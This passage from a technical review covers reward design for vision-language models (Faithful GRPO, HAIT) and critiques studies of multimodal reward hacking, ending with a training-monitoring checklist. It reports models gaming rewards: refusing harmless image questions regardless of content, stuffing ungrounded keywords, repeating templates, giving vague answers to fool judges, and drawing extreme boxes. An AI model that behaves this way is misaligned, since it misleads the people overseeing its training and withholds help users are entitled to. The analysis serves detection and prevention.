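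Results for visual reasoning also differ. In SAIL-RL, multiplying the scores beat adding them by about three points on two benchmarks. But Kancheti and colleagues found that a partly multiplied reward did worse than an added one (their method is described below).

### Weights that change during training

The best balance may differ between the start and the end of training. HAIT, a method for training models to write captions, changes its weights between the first and second passes through the data:

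| Component | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0.05 | 0 |
| Avoiding objects that are absent from the image | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Preferring the reference caption where it differs from the model's own | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Rating by a judge model | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The idea is to teach basic grounding first and then correct finer errors. When researchers trained with one component at a time, the reward for avoiding absent objects lowered the CHAIR rates fastest, so it is a natural one to reduce later. Its influence would shrink anyway once most captions in a group mentioned no absent objects, because those captions would all get the same score from it.

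On POPE's adversarial split, HAIT raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 82.3% to 86.7%. Precision rose by 6.7 points and recall by 0.4, so the model produced fewer false positives without missing more real objects. The trained model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't show how much the changing reward weights contributed.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses GDPO and gradually increases the weight of a reward based on a knowledge graph, a structured record of facts and their relations. It applies this weight after normalising each component's advantage separately, so dividing by the group's standard deviation can't cancel the weight.

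Both methods need someone to decide in advance how the weights should change. A constraint instead sets a minimum score for each component, and training adjusts that component's weight according to how far the model is from reaching that minimum.

### How Faithful GRPO enforces its constraints

Kancheti and colleagues use this approach in Faithful GRPO. The model maximises the usual reward for answer and format, subject to minimum average scores on three other components:

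- **Consistency** is 1 if a text-only judge finds that the answer follows from the trace, and 0 otherwise.
- **Semantic grounding** is the share of the trace's visual sentences that a vision-language judge marks correct. The judge sees the image, the question and the preceding sentences.
- **The box score** measures how well the boxes in the trace match the reference boxes.

For the box score, a program pairs the model's $N$ boxes with the $M$ reference boxes in the way that gives the best total match, then computes

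$$r_G=\frac{1}{\max(N,M)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\mathrm{CIoU}$$

CIoU, or complete intersection over union, is the usual overlap score with deductions for the distance between the boxes' centres and for differences in shape. If there are two reference boxes and the model draws three, two of which match with a CIoU of 0.8 each, the score is 1.6/3, or 0.53. Dividing by the larger of the two box counts penalises both missing and surplus boxes.

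The consistency and semantic scores count only for correct answers, so the model can't satisfy the constraints with coherent but wrong responses. The box score counts only for questions from datasets with reference boxes, whether or not the answer is correct.

Faithful GRPO normalises each component separately, as GDPO does, and combines them as

$$A=A_{\mathrm{task}}+\lambda_C A_C+\lambda_S A_S+\lambda_G A_G$$

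Each $\lambda$ is a multiplier, which works as an adjustable weight. All three start at 1. After each batch, the program compares the component's average score $\bar c_k$ with its threshold $\tau_k$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda_k+\eta(\tau_k-\bar c_k),\,0,\,5\big)$$

The rate $\eta$ is 0.05, and the clip keeps the multiplier between 0 and 5. The threshold is 0.95 for consistency and semantic grounding. If the consistency multiplier is 1 and the batch scores 0.74, the new multiplier is

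$$1+0.05\times(0.95-0.74)=1.0105$$

A multiplier can rise much faster than it falls. With a threshold of 0.95, even a perfect batch lowers it by only 0.0025, so falling from 1 to 0 would take at least 400 batches.

To see what a larger multiplier does, suppose two of four rollouts have correct answers, but one of those answers contradicts its trace. This example leaves out the two grounding components and assumes that wrong answers score 0 for consistency.

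| Rollout | Task advantage | Consistency advantage | Total, $\lambda_C=1$ | Total, $\lambda_C=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | +1 | +1.73 | +2.73 | +4.46 |
| Correct but inconsistent | +1 | −0.58 | +0.42 | −0.15 |
| Each wrong answer | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 | −2.15 |

At the starting multiplier, training still reinforces the inconsistent rollout. Training begins to discourage that rollout once the multiplier passes about 1.73. Reaching that value would take around 70 batches if each one scored 0.74.

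### What Faithful GRPO achieved

Kancheti and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 example traces, then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 49,000 questions, with five rollouts each. With only the task reward, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps, but the inconsistency rate also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. So part of the improvement in answers came with traces that no longer supported them.

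The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of spatial reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.16% | 26.12% |
| Consistency and box scores, added | 64.97% | 4.22% |
| Consistency and box scores, multiplied | 63.47% | 19.61% |
| Faithful GRPO, consistency only | 66.16% | 0.54% |
| Faithful GRPO, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.32% | 1.11% |
| Faithful GRPO, adaptive multipliers | 67.16% | 1.73% |

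The full method also raised semantic grounding from 72.7% to 86.0%. On MindCube, a benchmark of questions about scenes shown in several images, the score rose from 37.3% to 60.1%. These scores measure the share of visual sentences that are correct, so they don't show whether the model also described less.

More than half of the gain in average accuracy came from MindCube, where accuracy rose by 7.6 points. Accuracy on OmniSpatial, another test of spatial reasoning, rose by 3.9 points. The task-only model was also most inconsistent on these two benchmarks, with inconsistency rates of 57.1% and 44.0%. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other five. On three benchmarks, the trained model still scored below the original Qwen model answering without a reasoning trace. A 3-billion-parameter version gained 1.1 points on average over task-only training.

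### Which part of the method helped

Kancheti and colleagues call separate normalisation the main reason for the improvement. It helps only when the rollouts' scores for a component differ slightly and another component with a larger spread would otherwise outweigh them. It does not help when all the rollouts for a question get the same score, although Kancheti and colleagues say it preserves a constraint that an ordinary sum can erase in that case. If every rollout scores 1 for consistency, subtracting the mean leaves 0 under either method, and no multiplier can change that.

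The experiments don't isolate its effect either. The added and multiplied rewards include the consistency and box scores but not the semantic score, whereas the versions of Faithful GRPO use either consistency alone or all three. No pair of runs uses the same components with and without separate normalisation. The formulas also differ in other respects:

$$R_{\mathrm{add}}=\tfrac13 r_{\mathrm{acc}}+\tfrac13 r_{\mathrm{acc}}r_C+\tfrac13 r_{\mathrm{fmt}}r_G$$

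$$R_{\mathrm{mult}}=\tfrac12 r_{\mathrm{acc}}r_C+\tfrac12 r_{\mathrm{fmt}}r_G$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{acc}}$ and $r_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ are the scores for answer and format. The "multiplicative" reward is a sum of two products. A wrong answer with the right format and perfect boxes earns 0.5, as much as a correct, consistent answer with useless boxes. In the additive version, they earn 0.33 and 0.67. The greater weight on boxes may explain why the multiplicative reward lowered accuracy. It doesn't explain the high inconsistency rate, because a correct answer that contradicts its trace earns nothing from the first product. The result is therefore weak evidence against gates in general.

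A fairer test would run ordinary GRPO with all three scores and the same masks and weights. The added reward had already removed 21.9 of the 26.1 points of inconsistency while lowering accuracy by 0.2 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from simply including a consistency score.

The inconsistency rate was slightly higher with adaptive multipliers (1.73%) than with fixed ones (1.11%). Adapting the multipliers raised average accuracy by 0.84 points, but the paper gives only one figure for each version and doesn't estimate how much results would vary between runs. Two of the seven benchmarks have only 150 and 300 questions, so an average difference this small could be chance.

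The thresholds work as targets, although the paper describes them as hard constraints. Semantic grounding averaged 86.0% in the tests, below the training threshold of 95%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests used new questions and the training average covers only correct answers. Even so, the method doesn't guarantee that a model will meet the thresholds. Each multiplier is capped at 5, which limits the pressure to meet its threshold.

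Some of the paper's details conflict. The abstract says inconsistency fell from 24.5%, but the results and conclusion say it fell from 26.1%. The box threshold is 0.7 in the main text but 0.65 in the list of settings, and the KL penalty weight appears as both 0.001 and 0.01.

A more serious conflict is over which model judged the training outputs. According to the main text, Qwen3-VL-30B supplied the consistency and semantic scores in training and GPT-5.4 supplied them in testing, which would make the test fairly independent of the reward. According to the appendix, GPT-5.4 produced all the constraint scores in the paper. If that includes training, the model learned to satisfy the same judge that later measured its improvement. Instead of the promised comparison between the semantic judge and human labels, the paper reports how often two language models agree on whether final answers match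 the reference. Their near-perfect agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.997) doesn't show how well the judges detect false visual claims or contradictory answers.

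## How these rewards are exploited

Reward hacking remains possible with any combination of reward components. Examples so far include captions that avoid errors by leaving out details, descriptions that contain a guessed answer, and models that rate their own misreadings as correct. Granting a component's reward only when the answer is correct prevents some of these exploits but not all.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with deliberately flawed rewards to see what they would learn. Rewarding overlap with a reference answer greatly reduced hacking, while adding a keyword check on visual details slightly increased it. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the program or model that checks it, called the verifier, is reliable. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the verifier's effect.

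### Refusals, ungrounded details and templates

The study used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the model sees an image and a request, and should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers fine-tuned each model on example responses, then trained it with GRPO on 649 clearly harmless or risky questions and tested it on 320 others. They describe three kinds of hack:

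- **Refusing regardless of the image.** The model declines to say how many cups are white, although the question is harmless and the photograph is clear.
- **Naming visual details without grounding.** The response mentions objects to collect a reward for visual evidence, without describing them correctly or using them.
- **Fixed templates.** The model gives the same high-scoring wording whatever the question.

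The response "I cannot assist. The image contains cups" would belong to all three groups if the model gave it for every photograph. Only ungrounded details are hallucination in the usual sense, but the other two groups can distort a hallucination rate, since a model that refuses everything makes no false visual claims.

### What each reward pays for

The simplest reward looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with a risk label:

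| Question | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

This reward, which Yao and colleagues call "outcome-only", is cruder than the answer-only reward because it does not depend on whether an answer is correct. It also deducts 0.01 per word, so a short, useless reply to a harmless question scores higher than a long, helpful one.

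The scores favour refusal when the model is unsure. If a question from the clean set has a probability $p$ of being risky, refusing earns an average of $4.5p-1.5$ and answering earns $1.5-4.5p$, so refusing scores higher once $p$ exceeds one third. In the clean training set, 36% of questions are risky, so a model that ignored both image and question would earn about +0.12 by always refusing and −0.12 by always answering. In the version with ambiguous questions, always refusing would earn an average of +0.72 and always answering roughly 0.

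The "answer-aware" reward halves the weight of the refusal scores, adjusts them, and adds

$$k=3\sqrt{\text{share of the reference answer's words that the response contains}}$$

This is still keyword matching. "Three cups are blue and one is white" contains every word of "three cups are white and one is blue", so it earns the full 3 points.

The "evidence-aware" reward adds a list of things visible in each image, about 19 on average, which a larger model wrote in advance. If $m$ is the share of the list that the response mentions, and $n$ is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer, the reward gains

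$$0.5\times1.5\sqrt{m}\;-\;0.8\times2n$$

The formula penalises the word "teapot" if there is no teapot, but it checks words rather than statements. If the list is "blue", "white", "cup" and "table", then "A blue table with a white cup" earns the full evidence score, even if the table is brown. The formula also penalises "crockery", a correct word that isn't on the list, as much as "teapot".

### Measuring hacks

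A judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, receives the image, question, risk label, reference answer and response, and decides whether the response is a hack. The *Reward Hacking Rate* is the share of all outputs that it labels as hacks. The *Newly Rewarded Failure Rate* is the same share, but only among outputs that earn a higher reward than the fine-tuned model's response to the same question:

$$\Pr\big[\text{hack}\;\big|\;r(\text{after RL})>r(\text{before RL})\big]$$

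Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are hacks. The reward rose for 50 outputs, and 30 of those are hacks. The Reward Hacking Rate is then 40%, and the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is 30 of 50, or 60%. Hacks make up 20% of the other 50 outputs, so they are concentrated where the reward rose.

Yao and colleagues found this pattern at 2B and 32B with both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, and concluded that reinforcement learning creates failures. The metric can't establish that, because it includes cases where the earlier response was also a hack. If 25 of the 30 newly rewarded hacks replaced earlier hacks, perhaps because a long refusal became a shorter one, training created only five. Counting only questions on which the earlier response was sound would fix this.

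Direct comparisons are better evidence of damage. The judge also scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. With the outcome-only reward, the 32B model's response got worse on 54.9% of questions. With the answer-aware reward, it got worse on 26.4%, although the average score rose by 0.22 points.

Neither metric measures how often the model hallucinates. The judge's instructions for identifying hacks mostly describe needless refusals and overly cautious answers, and none of the criteria covers whether the visual details are true.

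### Better answers helped, keywords did not

The table shows the Reward Hacking Rate on clearly harmless or risky questions.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, checked by keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Making the reward answer-aware prevented about 55 hacks in 320 responses from the 2B model. Larger models hacked less with every reward, but the 32B model with the outcome-only reward still hacked more often than the 8B model with the answer-aware reward.

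The keyword check added only about 7 to 11 hacks at each size. Any one of these increases could be due to chance, but finding one at all four sizes makes the effect more credible, though the four tests share the same questions. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to keyword stuffing, in which the model mentions listed objects just to collect the reward. The formula rewards this, but their judge wasn't told to look for it, so the hacking rates don't measure how often it happened.

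Hacking became more common when the researchers added ambiguous questions to both training and testing. The 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% with the keyword check. Part of the rise may come from the harder test. But with the outcome-only reward, some of it follows directly from the scoring, which gives a higher reward for refusing an ambiguous question than for answering it. The reference responses answer such questions and add a brief safety note.

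The study also includes chart questions. A reward for format alone produced a 4.7-fold gain in reward but only a 1.1-fold gain in accuracy.

### Does GRPO resist hacking?

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues used GRPO, DAPO and RLOO to train models with a reward that strongly favored one exact refusal sentence. That sentence earned +5, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and everything else earned −1, with a further deduction for length. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

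GRPO's hacking rate was 48–53% across model sizes, and RLOO's was 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B parameters to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. The researchers recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable.

In this test, however, hacking means learning to produce what the reward favors, so an algorithm that learns slowly looks robust. If one of eight rollouts contains the exact sentence and the other seven earn −1, that rollout has an advantage of about +2.65 with GRPO and +6 with RLOO. At 2B, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Comparing the algorithms at the same reward, rather than after the same amount of training, would show whether GRPO is less prone to learning the template or only learns it more slowly.

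### Does the verifier decide the outcome?

On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge model that was given the image. A grounded response earned +2, a partly grounded one +0.5 and an ungrounded one −2, and these scores were weighted by half. Hacking fell to 8.5%, from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward. Because the keyword check had raised hacking on the safety questions, they conclude that the verifier's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps.

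The verifier isn't the only difference between these experiments:

- The tasks differ. Deciding whether to refuse is central to the safety questions, but not to reading a chart.
- Qwen3-VL-235B supplied the grounding score in chart training and also did the evaluation. The trained model may have learned what this judge likes. An appendix states that the evaluator never took part in training, which is true only of the safety experiments.
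- The reduction is 1.5 points. On a test of 320 questions, that would be about five responses, and the paper doesn't describe the chart dataset or give its size.
- The judge replaces both the reward for listed objects and the penalty for unlisted words, so the two rewards differ in more than who does the checking.

A model can also exploit the judge-based reward by refusing to answer. Refusals skip the judge and get a grounding score of 0, while an ungrounded answer loses 1 point after weighting. On this component alone, and ignoring partly grounded answers, a model scores higher on average by refusing when its answer has less than an even chance of being judged grounded.

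A clean comparison would change only the verifier and keep the starting model, images, questions, evidence to check, and scores for passing and failing the same. It would need several training runs with each verifier, a judge from another model family for testing, and human labels for a sample. The test should count false visual claims separately from refusals.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used much of this design with text-only medical and scientific questions. They kept the questions and grading criteria fixed and changed the training judge. Three models from different families then evaluated the responses. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three evaluators rejected.

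With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% and 19–28%. The better judge reduced exploitation substantially but didn't end it. The most common error was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A visual judge could make the same mistake by accepting "three white cups stand to the right of a blue one" after confirming only the colours.

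Checking responses more accurately also can't make up for a poor list of criteria. In the same study, even when a strong judge had supplied the reward during training, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original model. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate.

### Why the error rate is not enough

A judge model can be easier to exploit than a rule-based verifier. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rewards from a fine-tuned mathematics judge diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 training iterations, while those from a rule-based verifier stayed close to them. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that multimodal reward models can also learn shortcuts from text alone, so a judge that receives images may still approve a description because it sounds plausible.

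What matters most is whether the model can learn to trigger an error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of this problem, mostly on text. If a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad responses and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones at random, its average reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of false descriptions and rejects 20% of true ones. The difference in average reward between true and false descriptions is then 0.7 instead of 1. Training still pushes in the right direction, only with a weaker signal.

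Reward errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. In another, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

This suggests a more precise version of Yao and colleagues' conclusion. The problem with keyword matching is that its errors are predictable, since mentioning a listed object is always rewarded. A judge with a higher error rate could be safer if its errors are hard to trigger on purpose.

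### Other cases in multimodal models

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a model that learned to fool a judge by giving answers too vague to be wrong. After more than 500 training iterations, it answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". When asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it gave "a velocity very close to the speed of light".

A weak reward for one task can also harm performance on other tasks. In another run from the same report, questions about science and mathematics had a carefully tuned verifier, but questions about several images had a poor one, which the model learned to exploit. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped rising and scores on related benchmarks fell sharply.

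*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) surveys further cases. Some models invent arithmetic that happens to produce the right answer. Others repeat the premises or add empty sentences to make their reasoning look rigorous, which could raise their average step score.

Models that locate objects can exploit the reward by drawing extremely large or small boxes. If the reward checks only whether a box contains the target, a box around the whole image always succeeds. If it checks only whether the box's centre lies inside the target, a one-pixel box inside the target is enough. Among the remedies the survey describes, GUI-G1 adds a penalty based on box size, VLM-R1 penalises redundant predictions, and Vision-R1 requires more overlap as training continues.

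### What to monitor during training

A rising reward can't show whether a model is improving or hacking the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the rest of the training record can't show this either if all its information about correctness comes from the verifier. If a verifier accepts 60 responses, the rewards, probabilities and gradients are the same whether all 60 are accurate or 20 of them describe invented objects. Monitoring therefore requires checking whether responses are correct without relying on the verifier.

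The table matches a check to each failure.

| Failure | What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing regardless of the image | Refusals on questions that the image can answer | The rate rises, or stays the same when a different image makes the request risky |
| Naming details without grounding | Correct and false visual claims, counted by people or a separate judge | The model mentions more objects, but a smaller share of its claims are true |
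| Fixed templates | The share of responses with nearly the same wording | A few phrases cover more and more questions |
| Ignoring the image | Answers to pairs of images with different correct answers | More answers stay the same |
| Fooling the judge | The reward and an outside judge's score for the same responses | The reward rises while the outside score stalls or falls |
| Extreme boxes | The size and number of boxes | Boxes shrink to a point, fill the image or multiply |
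| A weak verifier harming other tasks | Reward and accuracy for each task separately | One task's reward climbs while accuracy on others falls |

Tests of refusal should replace one real image with another, not with a blank one. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image to a text request clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 settings, making them stricter in ten and looser in seven. Tests should also distinguish partial help from refusal, which a search for phrases such as "I cannot" would not do. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal, separates direct refusals from "safe completions", which give useful help without the unsafe part.

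Many training runs already track the KL divergence from the reference model, but this is a poor way to detect reward hacking. Wang and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. A model can start naming ungrounded objects with only a small change in its overall divergence.

Checks need to be frequent early in training. In Xu's experiment with shuffled video frames, the model adopted the shortcut within about eight steps, so a check every 50 steps could have missed the whole change.

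Reviewers can focus on responses whose reward has risen since an earlier checkpoint, if they also look at the earlier responses. They also need a random sample to estimate the overall rate of reward hacking. With a small sample, they can detect only large changes in that rate. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen responses are hacks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%.

At least some of these checks should be kept out of the reward, because a model trained against a warning signal can learn to keep the signal low without fixing the fault.
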